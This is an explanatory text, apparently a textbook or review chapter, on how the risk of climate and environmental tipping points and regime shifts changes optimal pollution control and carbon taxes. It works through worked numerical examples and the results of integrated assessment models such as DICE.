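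The general tax formula explains why a fixed hazard (h′ = 0) has such different effects in different models. The tax is then a weighted average of the cost of a unit of pollution if the shift could never happen and the cost of the same unit to people living after the shift. The weight on the later cost is h/(ρ + h + δ), which is one sixth in this example at a hazard of 1%. If pollution does more harm after the shift, the average rises and the planner emits less. If pollution no longer matters after the shift, because nobody is left to suffer from it, the average falls and the planner emits more. In the fishery where growth slows, an extra fish is worth the same before and after the shift, so the hazard doesn't change the planner's emissions.

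If the hazard also rises with the stock, the planner has a second reason to emit less. Suppose each unit of pollution adds 0.04 percentage points to the annual hazard, so the hazard would be 1% a year at 25 units. The best stock is then 22.7 units. If the hazard were instead fixed at the level this stock produces, the planner would choose a stock of about 23.7.

De Zeeuw and Zemel show that this second reason can be strong enough to make the planner pollute less before the shift than after it. This happens if

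h′ > 2(ρ + h)/Q̂,

where Q̂ is the optimal stock after the shift and the hazard and its slope are measured at that stock. After the shift, people limit pollution only because of the damage it does. Before the shift, they also limit it to prevent the shift.

The condition is hard to meet. Multiplying both sides by Q̂/h shows that a 1% increase in the stock must raise the hazard by more than 2%. A hazard proportional to the stock or to its square never meets the condition, but one that rises suddenly can. If the annual hazard in the example were zero up to 16 units and then rose by one percentage point with each additional unit, the planner would hold the stock at 16 and the shift would never happen. If a shift somehow did occur, the planner would then let the stock settle at 16.7.

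A planner who knows exactly where a threshold lies may still decide to cross it. In an example from de Zeeuw and Zemel's model, the planner stops at the threshold and stays there if it is above a pollution stock of 9.5 units. If the threshold is lower, staying below it forever would mean giving up too many benefits from emissions, so the planner crosses it. Either way, the planner emits less from the start than if there were no threshold.

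### Which part of the climate tips

The same reasoning applies to carbon dioxide, but the answer depends on the kind of tipping point. *Climatic tipping points and optimal fossil fuel use* (Engström and Gars, 2015) considers four kinds in a growth model. Warming may start to do more damage, the oceans may absorb carbon more slowly in the long run, nature may take up a smaller share of new emissions straight away, or thawing ground may release a pulse of methane.

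If fossil fuel is abundant and the probability of tipping is fixed, the planner burns less fuel in advance only when tipping would increase damage or slow long-run absorption. Either change would make the carbon already in the air more harmful. A smaller immediate uptake would affect only emissions made after the shift. A methane pulse would make people poorer, but in this model it would not change the harm done by another tonne of carbon dioxide. If emissions do affect the probability, the planner burns less under all four threats. In that case, the planner would burn more after a methane pulse than before it, because there would be no pulse left to prevent.

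These results change when fossil fuel is scarce. Engström and Gars assume that production requires fossil fuel and that no clean substitute exists, so society eventually burns the whole reserve and policy can only change the timing. A shift that makes fuel more harmful to burn also lowers the value of fuel left in the ground, which is a reason to burn more of it now. They call this a green paradox effect, after economist Hans-Werner Sinn's argument that announcing strict future climate policies can lead oil producers to extract sooner.

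If the probability of tipping is fixed and the shift would reduce only the immediate uptake of carbon, this is the only effect, and the planner burns more fuel at the start than without the threat. The fuel reserve is like the fish that might vanish before anyone can sell them. The result would be weaker in an economy with clean energy, where society can leave some of its fuel in the ground for good. A methane pulse with a fixed probability still has no effect, and the effect of the other shifts generally depends on the whole future path of emissions.

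### The doomsday assumption

Much of the early literature, including Clarke and Reed's *Consumption/Pollution Tradeoffs in an Environment Vulnerable to Pollution-Related Catastrophic Collapse* (1994) and Tsur and Zemel's *Pollution Control in an Uncertain Environment* (1998), found that the threat of catastrophe had an ambiguous effect on pollution. De Zeeuw and Zemel trace this result to the assumption that the catastrophe is a doomsday event. They also place Gjerde, Grepperud and Kverndokk's *Optimal Climate Policy under the Possibility of a Catastrophe* (1999) in this group, citing it for the point that the higher discount rate dominates when the hazard doesn't depend on pollution. These models correspond to the fishery that may collapse. Tsur and Zemel's 1998 paper belongs only partly to the group because it also covered events that recur.

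A doomsday event has the opposite effect on the best pollution stock from a very damaging regime shift, though it sounds like the worst possible one. In de Zeeuw and Zemel's model, the best stock before the shift falls towards zero as the damage coefficient after the shift grows without limit. In the numerical example, replacing the shift with a doomsday event that has a fixed hazard of 1% raises the best stock from 25 to 27.3.

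The threat of a doomsday event does not always justify less pollution. One reason is that pollution left behind after doomsday harms nobody. Another is that doomsday destroys the value of the world at the time, and a more polluted world is worth less. In the example, the value of holding the pollution stock steady falls from 4.8 at about 14 units to 2.1 at 25 units, and becomes negative above 28.6 units. Above that level, the damage each year exceeds the benefit from emissions, so doomsday would be a gain rather than a loss.

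That conclusion depends on what counts as zero welfare, which the example sets at the welfare of a society with no emissions and no pollution. Suppose people also enjoy 0.5 units of welfare a year from things unrelated to emissions, such as family life. This constant would not matter in de Zeeuw and Zemel's regime shift, because people would enjoy it both before and after, but a doomsday event would take it away. If the hazard rises by 0.04 percentage points with each unit of pollution, the doomsday planner chooses a stock of 27.4 without the constant, which is above the safe level of 25, and 24.7 with it, which is below.

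In the earlier hazard tax example, moving the zero point tripled the tax. Here it determines whether the threat is a reason for precaution at all. The zero point matters only because the hazard depends on pollution, so the planner weighs what is lost by polluting less against everything the catastrophe would destroy. If the hazard were fixed, the planner would choose 27.3 with or without the constant.

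A fishery seems to avoid the problem if its value is only the money it earns, because a collapsed fishery earns nothing. The fish may also provide things that this value leaves out. Suppose a collapse also killed a reef that shelters the coast from storms. In the example with the flat hazard, where the planner reduced the stock to 0.436, the threat would justify keeping more fish than in a safe world if the shelter were worth more than about four and a half times the annual catch. De Zeeuw and Zemel advise caution in using doomsday models to design policy, despite their simplicity.

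Palokangas (2025), in *Optimal Green Shift, R&D-Generated Growth, and the Risk of Environmental Disaster*, models an economy in which firms choose between a technology that uses carbon energy and one that uses only labour, while research raises the productivity of both. Pollution raises the probability of a disaster that would permanently reduce the quality of nature and, with it, the welfare people get from consumption. He derives a carbon tax with two parts, one for the immediate damage from pollution and a precautionary one that the government charges only until a disaster occurs. He finds no reason to tax or subsidise research once this carbon tax is in place.

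Two opposing forces affect the precautionary part of the tax. It is proportional to how much an extra unit of pollution raises the probability of disaster and to the share of welfare the disaster would destroy. But the planner also discounts the future at a rate that includes the probability of disaster multiplied by that share, which lowers this part of the tax. A 1% annual chance of losing a fifth of all welfare adds 0.2 percentage points to the discount rate, whereas a 1% annual chance of doomsday adds a full point.

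Palokangas allows the elasticity of marginal utility, η, to be above or below one, but in his model a disaster reduces welfare only if η is below one. Welfare is the quality of nature multiplied by c^(1−η)/(1 − η), where c is consumption. If η = 2 and the quality of nature is 1, welfare is −1/c. A disaster that lowers the quality of nature to 0.8 raises welfare to −0.8/c. The case for a precautionary tax therefore fails when η is above one, unless the disaster enters the welfare function in another way.

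### Several threats at once

The models so far include only one danger that society can act on. Martin and Pindyck (2015) argued that when there are several, it is misleading to judge each one separately. In their model, as Tsur and Zemel describe it, consumption grows at a given rate, and each of several kinds of catastrophe would permanently cut it by a random fraction. Society can reduce or remove each threat with a one-time upfront investment. Because the catastrophes and the cost of averting them are large compared with the economy, a decision about one threat changes the conditions for deciding about the next.

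Suppose welfare is −1/c, where c is consumption, and averting either of two catastrophes takes 40% of a society's original income. Averting one lowers consumption from 1 to 0.6 and welfare from −1 to −1.67, a loss of 0.67. Averting the other as well lowers consumption to 0.2 and welfare to −5, a further loss of 3.33. The second project therefore reduces welfare five times as much as the first, although both take the same amount of income. Each project might pass a cost-benefit test on its own, while the two together would fail.

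Martin and Pindyck treated the hazards as fixed, except that an upfront investment could reduce them. Tsur and Zemel replied with a model in which each hazard is proportional to its own stock of pollution and society can spend income on abatement every year. They were testing whether the argument still holds when people can spread the cost over time and adjust it in small steps. They also use −1/c for welfare, but in their model each catastrophe multiplies welfare by a number greater than one, which makes it more negative.

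A doomsday event makes the planner less patient, but a catastrophe in Tsur and Zemel's model leaves people alive and worse off, so extra consumption is worth more to them. If consumption is steady, the planner values it as if the discount rate were ρ minus the sum, over all threats, of the hazard times the proportional loss. If that sum reached ρ, the expected losses would grow as fast as discounting shrinks them and welfare would be infinitely bad, so no acceptable plan can let the stocks rise that far.

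Other threats can therefore push abatement in either direction. They make the future matter more, which favours abatement, but dealing with them uses up income, which makes further abatement more painful. In Tsur and Zemel's example, the discount rate is 3%, income is 1, and stopping emissions of any one pollutant takes half of that income. The example covers mild threats, where each unit of pollution adds 0.1 percentage points to the expected yearly loss, and severe threats, where it adds a full point.

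| Threats society faces | Spending on each threat | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| One mild | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| One severe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two mild | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Two severe | 0.49 and 0.49 | 0.02 |
| One mild and one severe | 0.30 and 0.50 | 0.20 |

In this example, adding a second mild threat happens to leave spending on the first unchanged. If the threats were even milder, adding another would raise spending on each, because society would still have plenty of income left and the greater danger would matter more. Adding another would lower spending on each if the threats were more severe.

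The result for two severe threats is hard to take literally because it leaves society living on 2% of its income. Eliminating both pollutants would take all of society's income and make welfare, −1/c, infinitely bad, so the planner stops just short of eliminating them. Tsur and Zemel chose the numbers as an illustration, and few pollutants would cost so much to remove.

Suppose one threat is mild and the other severe. On its own, the mild pollutant would settle at 10 units. When the severe threat is added, the planner eliminates the severe pollutant completely, just as it would if that were the only threat, and lets the mild one rise to 20 units, although nothing about the mild pollutant has changed. A regulator who dealt with the two separately would spend 0.90 on abatement instead of 0.80 and leave people with half the consumption they would have under the joint plan.

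## How much does tipping risk add to the optimal carbon tax?

To estimate how much the risk adds to the optimal tax on a real pollutant, economists add tipping points to an integrated assessment model, a computer model that links the world economy to the climate. The best known is William Nordhaus's DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. In DICE, the world produces a single output, and production emits carbon dioxide unless the planner pays to prevent it. The gas accumulates and warms the planet, which destroys a share of output. Each year the planner divides the remaining output between consumption, investment and cutting emissions. The optimal carbon tax is the discounted damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide when the planner follows the best path.

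In the standard DICE model, damage increases smoothly with warming. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, added a temperature threshold beyond which the climate's behavior changes permanently. Their earlier working paper, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012), describes the model and its results in detail.

### A threshold somewhere above today's temperature

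Lemoine and Traeger study two kinds of tipping point, one at a time. In the first, warming strengthens the feedbacks that amplify it, for instance because thawing ground releases methane or shrinking ice sheets reflect less sunlight. Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, then rises from 3°C to 4, 5 or 6°C. In the second, oceans, soils and forests absorb less carbon, which cuts the flow of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere by 25, 50 or 75%. The planner knows which tipping point is possible and what effect it would have, but not the temperature that triggers it.

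The planner believes that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature so far and an upper limit T̄. In the main runs T̄ is 4.27°C above the temperature of 1900, which puts the expected threshold at 2.5°C for someone making the guess in 2005. If the temperature is T this year and T₊ next year, the chance of tipping in between is

h = (T₊ − T)/(T̄ − T)

while the temperature is rising, and zero when it is steady or falling. At 1°C of warming, a further 0.02°C in a year carries a risk of 0.02/3.27, or 0.6%. At 3°C the same step carries a risk of 1.6%. By then the planner has learned that the threshold is not below 3°C, so if it exists, it must lie in the narrower range that remains.

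In this model, the danger comes from further warming rather than from high temperatures themselves, as with the hidden thresholds that Nævdal studied, although Lemoine and Traeger still express the risk as a hazard rate.

### Where the cost of tipping comes from

Many earlier models subtracted a fixed amount of welfare when the catastrophe struck. Lemoine and Traeger set no such penalty. They work backwards. They first solve for the best policy in a world that has already tipped, which gives its value, V₁, for any combination of capital, carbon dioxide, temperature and date. They then use V₁ to solve for the value before tipping, V₀:

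V₀ = max { u + β[(1 − h)V₀₊ + hV₁₊] },

where u is this year's welfare, β is the weight on next year's welfare relative to this year's, and the plus signs mark next year's values. The planner chooses consumption and abatement knowing how a planner in the tipped world would respond.

The loss from tipping is V₀ − V₁, and it depends on what the planner can still do afterwards. When warming feedbacks strengthen, the planner sharply increases abatement. This prevents much of the extra warming if there is still little carbon dioxide in the air, but even drastic cuts can't quickly lower a high concentration, so the loss is larger the later tipping happens.

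When tipping instead weakens the carbon sinks, land and ocean may release carbon for a while whatever the planner does, so tipping is harmful even at a low CO2 concentration. Lemoine and Traeger also simulated a planner who knows nothing about tipping until it happens in 2075. The tax jumps more after tipping strengthens the feedback than after it weakens the sinks, and the planner then cuts emissions so sharply that peak warming ends up lower.

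### The odds of tipping and the cost of a tonne afterwards

The possibility of tipping adds two terms to the cost of emitting one more tonne. Leaving out discounting and the conversion from welfare into money, they are

(∂h/∂e)(V₀ − V₁) + h(∂V₀/∂e − ∂V₁/∂e),

where e is this year's emissions. The term on the left is the rise in the chance of tipping next year times the loss from tipping, and Lemoine and Traeger call it the marginal hazard effect. The other is the chance of tipping times the extra harm that the tonne would do in a tipped world, compared with a world that had not tipped. They call it the differential welfare impact. The split resembles the one in the general tax formula, except that the cost of a tonne after the event appears here as a difference from its cost before.

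The differential welfare impact can also be negative. One of their examples is a heavily indebted government that expects its creditors to forgive part of its debt after a crisis. Borrowing another euro makes a crisis more likely, but that euro would cost the government less after a crisis than without one, so the extra debt weakens its reason to avoid a crisis.

In the climate simulations, the immediate differential welfare impact is too small to plot on a chart because the hazard in any one year is so low. The marginal hazard effect is larger, and the effect of today's emissions on the odds of tipping in later years, which the formula includes in V₀, is larger still. Carbon dioxide keeps warming the planet long after its release, so a tonne emitted now can push the temperature over a threshold decades later.

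### What the simulations find

Without tipping points, the optimal tax in 2015 is about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide. It rises to $13.50 if the strongest version of the feedback shift is possible, and to $14 if the strongest version of the sink shift is possible. The effect on the tax grows with time. The proportional effect is largest shortly after 2050 for weaker sinks and shortly after 2100 for stronger feedbacks.

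The table shows peak warming on the optimal path if the world happens not to tip. The last column gives the chance that the threshold lies below that peak, calculated from the uniform belief with an upper limit of 4.27°C. For the run without tipping points, this is the risk a planner would take by ignoring them.

| Possible tipping point | Peak warming | Peak CO₂ (parts per million) | Chance of tipping |
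|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3°C | 637 | 73% |
| Feedback, weakest | 3.0°C | 592 | 64% |
| Feedback, strongest | 2.8°C | 560 | 58% |
| Sinks, weakest | 3.2°C | 617 | 70% |
| Sinks, strongest | 3.0°C | 588 | 64% |

The largest fall in peak warming is 0.5°C. Even then, the planner accepts a better than even chance of tipping, because in DICE avoiding the last half-degree or so costs more than it is worth. This is optimal only under the model's assumptions. If tipping did far more damage than doubling climate sensitivity does in DICE, the planner would stop warming much earlier.

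The result is sensitive to the upper limit T̄, which nobody has measured. With T̄ at 3°C, each step of warming covers a larger share of the range where the threshold might be, so the 2015 tax rises to as much as $16.5 and warming peaks just above 2.5°C. As T̄ rises towards 9°C, the optimal policy approaches the policy without tipping points. Lemoine and Traeger found that lowering the limit had a stronger effect than raising it.

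### Why the planner does not stop at the last safe temperature

Suppose the temperature has reached 2°C without tipping, so the planner knows that temperatures up to 2°C are safe. Emitting one tonne more than the amount that holds the temperature at 2°C would add a risk of tipping to the ordinary damage, while emitting one tonne less would avoid only the ordinary damage. The benefit from abatement therefore jumps at that level of emissions. The planner may hold the temperature at 2°C for a long time, until further abatement becomes cheap enough to be worth doing for the ordinary damage alone.

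When Lemoine and Traeger removed the delay between emissions and warming, the optimal temperature stayed flat for most of a century. It doesn't stay flat in their full model, because warming lags behind emissions and the temperature peaks only once the concentration of carbon dioxide is already falling. Holding the temperature steady from then on would mean increasing emissions, which is usually not optimal. The jump is also smaller in the full model, since a tonne emitted now has little effect on next year's temperature.

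In either version, the part of the tax that depends on tipping disappears once the temperature stops rising for good. Wiskich (2019) added a similar threshold to a simpler climate-economy model and also found that this part of the tax falls to zero by the time temperature peaks. The result would not hold if the hazard depended on the temperature itself, as in Muttoni's continuous-time version of DICE, because the danger would persist after warming stops.

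### Three tipping points at once

*Tipping the Climate Dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) models three tipping points, any combination of which can occur. One raises climate sensitivity to 5°C, and another halves the rate at which carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere. The third makes damage rise with the cube of warming instead of its square, which represents, for example, a collapsing ice sheet that raises sea levels quickly. This gives eight possible states. Lemoine and Traeger solve the model for each state in reverse order, starting with the one where all three points have tipped.

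| Possible tipping points | Tax in 2015 ($ per tonne) | Tax in 2050 ($ per tonne) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 15.3 |
| All three | 11.0 | 29.7 |

Considered separately, the damage shift adds $2.4 to the 2015 tax, the feedback shift adds $1.5 and the sink shift adds $1.1. The planner also keeps peak warming just below 3°C instead of letting it approach 4°C.

Together, the three tipping risks add 5% more to the optimal tax in 2015 than the sum of their separate effects, and 30% more in 2050. A tax that helps avoid one threshold also helps avoid the others, which reduces the combined effect. But this is outweighed because each shift makes the others worse. Stronger feedbacks bring more warming, and more warming does much more damage if damage rises with its cube.

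Lemoine and Traeger conclude that interactions are not crucial for policy, and that adding up the premiums from separate studies gives a reasonable approximation. That seems fair for the 2015 tax, but by 2050 the interaction accounts for about $3.3 of a $29.7 tax, which is harder to ignore. The thresholds in their model also affect each other only through temperature. If the collapse of one system directly triggered another, adding up separate premiums could miss more.

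The tax is a poor guide to the cost of waiting, because delaying optimal policy by up to 50 years hardly changes the tax the world should then start with. But waiting until 2050 costs $1.9 trillion, even if the planner switches to the best policy as soon as something tips. A planner who never switches unless the climate tips loses $2.7 trillion, and one who responds only to a second tipping point loses $3.9 trillion. In the published version, Lemoine and Traeger's *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (2016), tipping points raise the cost of delaying optimal policy by nearly 150%.

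### A lasting loss of productivity

The tax rises much more if tipping directly makes the economy less productive. In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's *Pricing Carbon and Adjusting Capital to Fend Off Climate Catastrophes* (2018), a climate shock permanently cuts productivity by 20%. The hazard of this shock starts at 2.5% a year and rises with the stock of carbon in the atmosphere, reaching 6.7% if the stock doubles. They calculate that if the stock doubled over 50 years and the hazard rose steadily to 6.7%, the chance of a catastrophe in that time would be 91%.

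They try a linear hazard and a quadratic one that is flatter at first and steeper later. Their optimal tax has the three parts from the general formula, which they call conventional, risk-averting and raising-the-stakes. The table gives the steady state before any catastrophe, with the tax in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Possible event | Ordinary damage | Added risk | Worse aftermath | Total tax | Capital (trillion $) |
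|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 378 |
| Productivity falls 20%, linear hazard | 4.3 | 35.0 | 15.4 | 54.8 | 492 |
| Productivity falls 20%, quadratic hazard | 5.7 | 51.9 | 13.7 | 71.2 | 465 |
| Productivity falls 10%, linear hazard | 3.8 | 12.4 | 13.7 | 29.8 | 431 |
| Productivity falls 10%, quadratic hazard | 4.7 | 24.2 | 12.5 | 41.5 | 421 |
| Climate sensitivity rises from 3°C to 4°C | 4.1 | 2.2 | 20.2 | 26.5 | 382 |
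| Shock destroys 20% of capital | 3.8 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 18.5 | 433 |
| Carbon stock jumps 20% | 3.8 | 1.4 | 11.7 | 16.9 | 381 |

The ordinary part falls from $15.4 to about $4 because it includes only damage done before the catastrophe, and at the hazards in the table, the planner doesn't expect that period to last long. The aftermath column includes gradual damage after the catastrophe.

The type of event determines which part of the added tax dominates. A fall in productivity is harmful in itself, so most of the added tax reflects the benefit of making the event less likely. A rise in climate sensitivity does its harm slowly, mainly by making each tonne already in the air more harmful, so most of the added tax reflects the benefit of limiting damage after the event. A loss of capital or a sudden pulse of carbon doesn't change the long-run steady state, because the economy can rebuild the capital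 and natural decay removes the carbon. The threat of either therefore adds little to the tax.

With the 20% productivity shock and the quadratic curve, halving the hazard at every level of carbon raises the tax slightly, from $71.2 to $73.1. As in the general formula, a lower marginal hazard reduces the tax and a lower total hazard raises it. The two effects roughly cancel here because the hazard is large compared with the discount rate. If the hazard were tiny, halving it would roughly halve the part of the tax that comes from added risk.

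### Saving as insurance, and how the tax reduces the need for it

Carbon taxes make a catastrophe less likely, while capital makes it easier to bear. People who have saved more can keep consuming after productivity falls, and because they are poorer by then, each dollar of capital is worth more to them. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw express this as an extra return on saving, the precautionary return:

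θ = h[u′(c after)/u′(c before) − 1].

Without gradual damage and with a linear hazard, θ is 1.24% a year in the steady state, where the hazard is 6.5% a year. A dollar is therefore worth about 19% more after the shock than before it. With the assumed elasticity of marginal utility of 2, this implies that consumption falls immediately by about 8%.

This saving adds capital, which raises production and demand for energy. When the hazard is constant and nobody can prevent the catastrophe, no carbon tax is worthwhile in this version of the model, and the planner responds only by saving. Capital rises from 392 to 472 trillion dollars, and the resulting pollution raises the carbon stock in the atmosphere from 1,731 to 1,838 billion tonnes.

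If the hazard rises with the carbon stock, the tax limits the stock and so reduces the risk that people are insuring against. De Zeeuw and van der Ploeg had found this in their earlier paper, and the two hazard curves illustrate it. With gradual damage still left out, the tax is $56.9 with the quadratic curve and $22.4 with the linear one. The quadratic curve calls for a higher tax because an extra tonne adds slightly more to the hazard at the stock the planner chooses, and because the hazard itself is lower, so the planner discounts future losses less. The carbon stock is 1,281 billion tonnes instead of 1,623 billion, and the hazard is 3.8% a year instead of 6.5%. Because a catastrophe is much less likely, the precautionary return falls from 1.24% to 0.99%, and the planner holds 486 trillion dollars of capital instead of 530 trillion. Consumption would therefore drop by about 11% in a catastrophe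 instead of 8%.

Even with the tax, some hazard remains at the optimal carbon stock, so the planner still needs to save and keeps far more capital than the 392 trillion dollars that would be optimal without any threat.

### Preparing for the shock

Society can also invest in adaptation, such as sea walls, storm barriers and crops suited to a warmer climate. In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, adaptation capital produces nothing before the catastrophe but reduces the fall in productivity afterward. The planner invests in it until the last dollar brings the same expected return as a dollar of productive capital. The expected return on adaptation is the yearly chance of a catastrophe times the benefit if one happens. The optimal amount of adaptation therefore rises with that chance, and with the carbon stock if more carbon makes a catastrophe more likely.

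Adaptation lowers the carbon tax by shrinking the loss, as in Tsur and Withagen's model. Even the prospect of adapting later weakens the case for cutting emissions today. In the earlier example based on de Zeeuw and Zemel's pollution model, the risk of a shift that would double the damage coefficient led the planner to hold the stock at 22.7 units instead of 25. If people could adapt for free after the shift, so that the coefficient rose by only 50%, the planner would choose a stock of 23.7.

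Higher emissions in that case aren't a mistake if the planner is right about the adaptation. If the adaptation costs more or works less well than expected, the extra pollution will already have been emitted.

### Why the estimates differ

The next table compares some of these results. The percentages are only roughly comparable because Lemoine and Traeger report the tax in particular years, whereas van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw report it in a steady state that the economy would take a long time to reach. The discount rate is the rate on welfare. For van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, it is an estimate implied by the size of their ordinary carbon tax.

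| Model | Event | Hazard | Loss | Discount rate | Change in tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemoine and Traeger | Climate sensitivity rises to 6°C | Threshold anywhere up to 4.27°C | Follows from extra warming | 1.5% | +35% in 2015 |
| Lemoine and Traeger | Sinks weaken by 75% | Threshold anywhere up to 4.27°C | Follows from longer-lived CO₂ | 1.5% | +40% in 2015 |
| Lemoine and Traeger | Three tipping points | Each threshold anywhere up to 7.8°C | Follows from warming and steeper damage | 1.5% | +93% in 2015, +94% in 2050 |
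| Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw | Productivity shock | 2.5% a year, 6.7% if carbon doubles | 10% of productivity, permanent | About 1.5% | +94% with linear hazard |
| Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw | Productivity shock | 2.5% a year, 6.7% if carbon doubles | 20% of productivity, permanent | About 1.5% | +256% with linear hazard |
| Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw | Loss of capital | 2.5% a year, 6.7% if carbon doubles | 20% of capital, recoverable | About 1.5% | +20% with quadratic hazard |

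The type and size of the loss explain more of the spread here than discounting does, since the discount rates are nearly the same. A productivity shock causes its full loss from the first year and is permanent, whereas a rise in climate sensitivity causes damage gradually through decades of additional warming, and the planner discounts that later damage. With the linear hazard, doubling the productivity loss from 10% to 20% nearly triples the added-risk part of the tax, from $12.4 to $35.0.

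The hazards, which are assumed rather than measured, also differ greatly. If the world warmed from 1°C to 2°C over 50 years, Lemoine and Traeger's single threshold would imply a 31% chance of tipping. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's illustration gives 91% over 50 years, though it assumes 3°C of additional warming.

The percentage increase also depends on the starting tax. Nordhaus had already raised the damage in DICE to account for catastrophes the model left out. Lemoine and Traeger removed this allowance, about half of the damage at 1°C of warming, for their three-threshold model, and their tax without tipping points is only $5.7. Adding $5.3 nearly doubles that tax, but would raise the $10 tax in their earlier paper by about half.

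Other models differ in what they count as a loss and in how much people dislike risk. *Environmental tipping points significantly affect the cost−benefit assessment of climate policies* includes losses outside economic output, such as services that ecosystems provide for free. It concludes that a tipping point could substantially raise today's optimal carbon tax even if it had no effect on market goods. Simon Dietz, James Rising, Thomas Stoerk and Gernot Wagner also found that tipping risks make emissions more costly than economists had acknowledged, according to Canary Media's *Economists must grapple with climate tipping points before it's too late*.

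*Optimal climate policy under tipping risk and temporal risk aversion* (2023) studies a planner with a different attitude to risk. Suppose either one coin toss decides whether every future generation will be rich or poor, or a separate toss decides it for each generation. A planner who adds up discounted welfare is indifferent, because each generation has the same odds either way. A planner with temporal risk aversion prefers separate tosses, because they make it unlikely that all generations will be badly off. An irreversible tipping point resembles the single toss. When the tipping point permanently raises economic damage by 10%, temporal risk aversion increases the social cost of carbon by 30%. This increase is on top of whatever the tipping point itself adds, so it isn't directly comparable with the other estimates.

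The same distinction complicates every row of the table. Adding a possible tipping point to a run raises the expected damage as well as the uncertainty, so comparing that run with one that has none doesn't isolate the effect of risk. That would require comparing the tipping point with a guaranteed loss of the same average size. *Social Cost of Carbon under stochastic tipping points* (Taconet, Guivarch and Pottier, 2019) examines when risk matters in its own right. With a 91% chance of catastrophe within 50 years, most of van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's premium probably reflects a loss that the planner expects, and only a small part is insurance against an unlikely one.

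## What if nobody knows the hazard or where the threshold lies?

The taxes described so far depend on hazard functions that economists assumed. No one has observed the modern climate crossing a tipping point, so there is no record for estimating how the odds rise with carbon dioxide. A planner may know only that a threshold lies somewhere above the levels already reached. Tsur and Zemel worked out the best policy for this case in the mid-1990s, and Nævdal applied a similar model in 2006 to a possible disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

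### A threshold between 0 and 100

Suppose a catastrophe happens as soon as the stock of pollution crosses a threshold, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100 units. The stock has reached 40 and nothing has happened. The threshold must then lie in the remaining 60 units, so the next unit has a 1 in 60 chance of crossing it. If that unit is safe, the chance for the one after it is 1 in 59. If the stock reaches 90 without a catastrophe, the chance for the next unit is 1 in 10.

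The chance of getting safely from 40 to 60 is 59/60 × 58/59 × … × 40/41, which equals 40/60. The rise therefore has a one in three chance of causing a catastrophe, whether it takes a year or a century. Only a new high is dangerous, so the society can stay at 40 forever, or fall to 30 and return to 40, without risk.

The figures assume that a threshold exists. If the planner had initially thought there was a 50% chance that none existed, the chance of the next unit crossing a threshold at a stock of 40 would be 1 in 160.

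### When to stop, and what tax to charge

Suppose a planner faces these odds in an economy with a discount rate of 3% and a decay rate of 2%, where the first unit of emissions is worth 1. When the stock is steady at Q, an extra unit of emissions is worth 1 − Q/160 and does ordinary damage of Q/160, so the best stock without a threshold is 80. Crossing the threshold would leave society 100 units worse off than staying put.

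Raising the stock permanently by one unit takes one unit of emissions now and 0.02 units a year afterwards to replace what decays. At a 3% discount rate, this is equivalent to emitting 1 + 0.02/0.03, or 1.67 units, today. The table compares the gain from this increase, net of ordinary damage, with the expected loss.

| Highest stock so far | Chance that the next unit crosses | Expected loss | Gain from a permanent extra unit |
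|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 20 | 1 in 80 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 40 | 1 in 60 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 60 | 1 in 40 | 2.50 | 0.42 |
| 80 | 1 in 20 | 5.00 | 0 |

A society that starts with a clean environment should let the stock rise to 20 and stop there. A society that has already reached 40 should stay at 40, because raising the stock further isn't worth the risk, and lowering it would give up useful emissions to avoid a danger that no longer exists. A society that starts anywhere from 20 to 80 should likewise stay where it is. Tsur and Zemel first obtained this result, and Liski and Salanié (2026) prove it under weaker assumptions in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*.

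With an ordinary hazard, the best long-run stock of pollution is the same wherever the society starts. Suppose the same economy faces a recurring event that costs 100 units each time, and each unit of pollution adds 0.025 percentage points to the event's annual probability. The best long-run stock is then 40.

Both economies need a tax of 0.75 to hold the stock at 40, because an extra unit of emissions is worth 0.75 at that level. But the taxes respond differently to new information about the loss. If the loss from the recurring event doubles to 200, the planner ends emissions, and if it halves to 50, the planner lets the stock rise to 60. With the hidden threshold, doubling or halving the loss changes neither the stock nor the tax, because any loss above 50 is enough to rule out the next step. The tax there depends on how much people value emissions, and the size of the catastrophe affects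 only whether to stop.

The tax also depends on history. A society that has safely reached a pollution level of 60 needs a tax of 0.625 to stay there, while one that stopped at 20 needs 0.875. The more polluted society has the lower tax because it took a larger risk and avoided catastrophe.

If the regulator sets the tax slightly too low, the stock slowly rises above its previous high and the danger returns. Capping the stock at that high would avoid this problem.

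Diekert (2015), in *Threatening Thresholds*, studies several users who share a resource that renews itself fully but collapses if their total use exceeds an unknown threshold. If increasing use is worthwhile at all, they increase it only once. Increasing it in stages would delay the benefit without reducing the total danger, which depends only on the final level of use. Diekert also notes that a catastrophic threshold can help users coordinate even when they don't cooperate, which a gradual harm might not do.

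### When survival does not prove safety

These results assume that the catastrophe happens as soon as pollution crosses the threshold. Liski and Salanié give the Greenland ice sheet as a case where it would not. Warming may already have triggered unstoppable melting, and nobody would know for a long time. In their model, crossing the threshold starts a random delay, and the planner sees only the catastrophe. They use "the legacy of the past" to mean the probability that past pollution has already triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not yet happened.

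Suppose the stock rose from 0 to 40 within a few years, and a triggered catastrophe has a 2% chance of arriving each year, so the average delay is 50 years. At first the planner has learned nothing, so the legacy is 40%, the original chance that the threshold lay below 40. Each year without a catastrophe makes it less likely that the threshold lies below 40.

| Years since the stock reached 40 | Chance that a catastrophe is under way | Chance that the next unit triggers one |
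|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1 in 100 |
| 20 | 31% | 1 in 87 |
| 50 | 20% | 1 in 75 |
| 100 | 8% | 1 in 65 |
| No delay | 0% | 1 in 60 |

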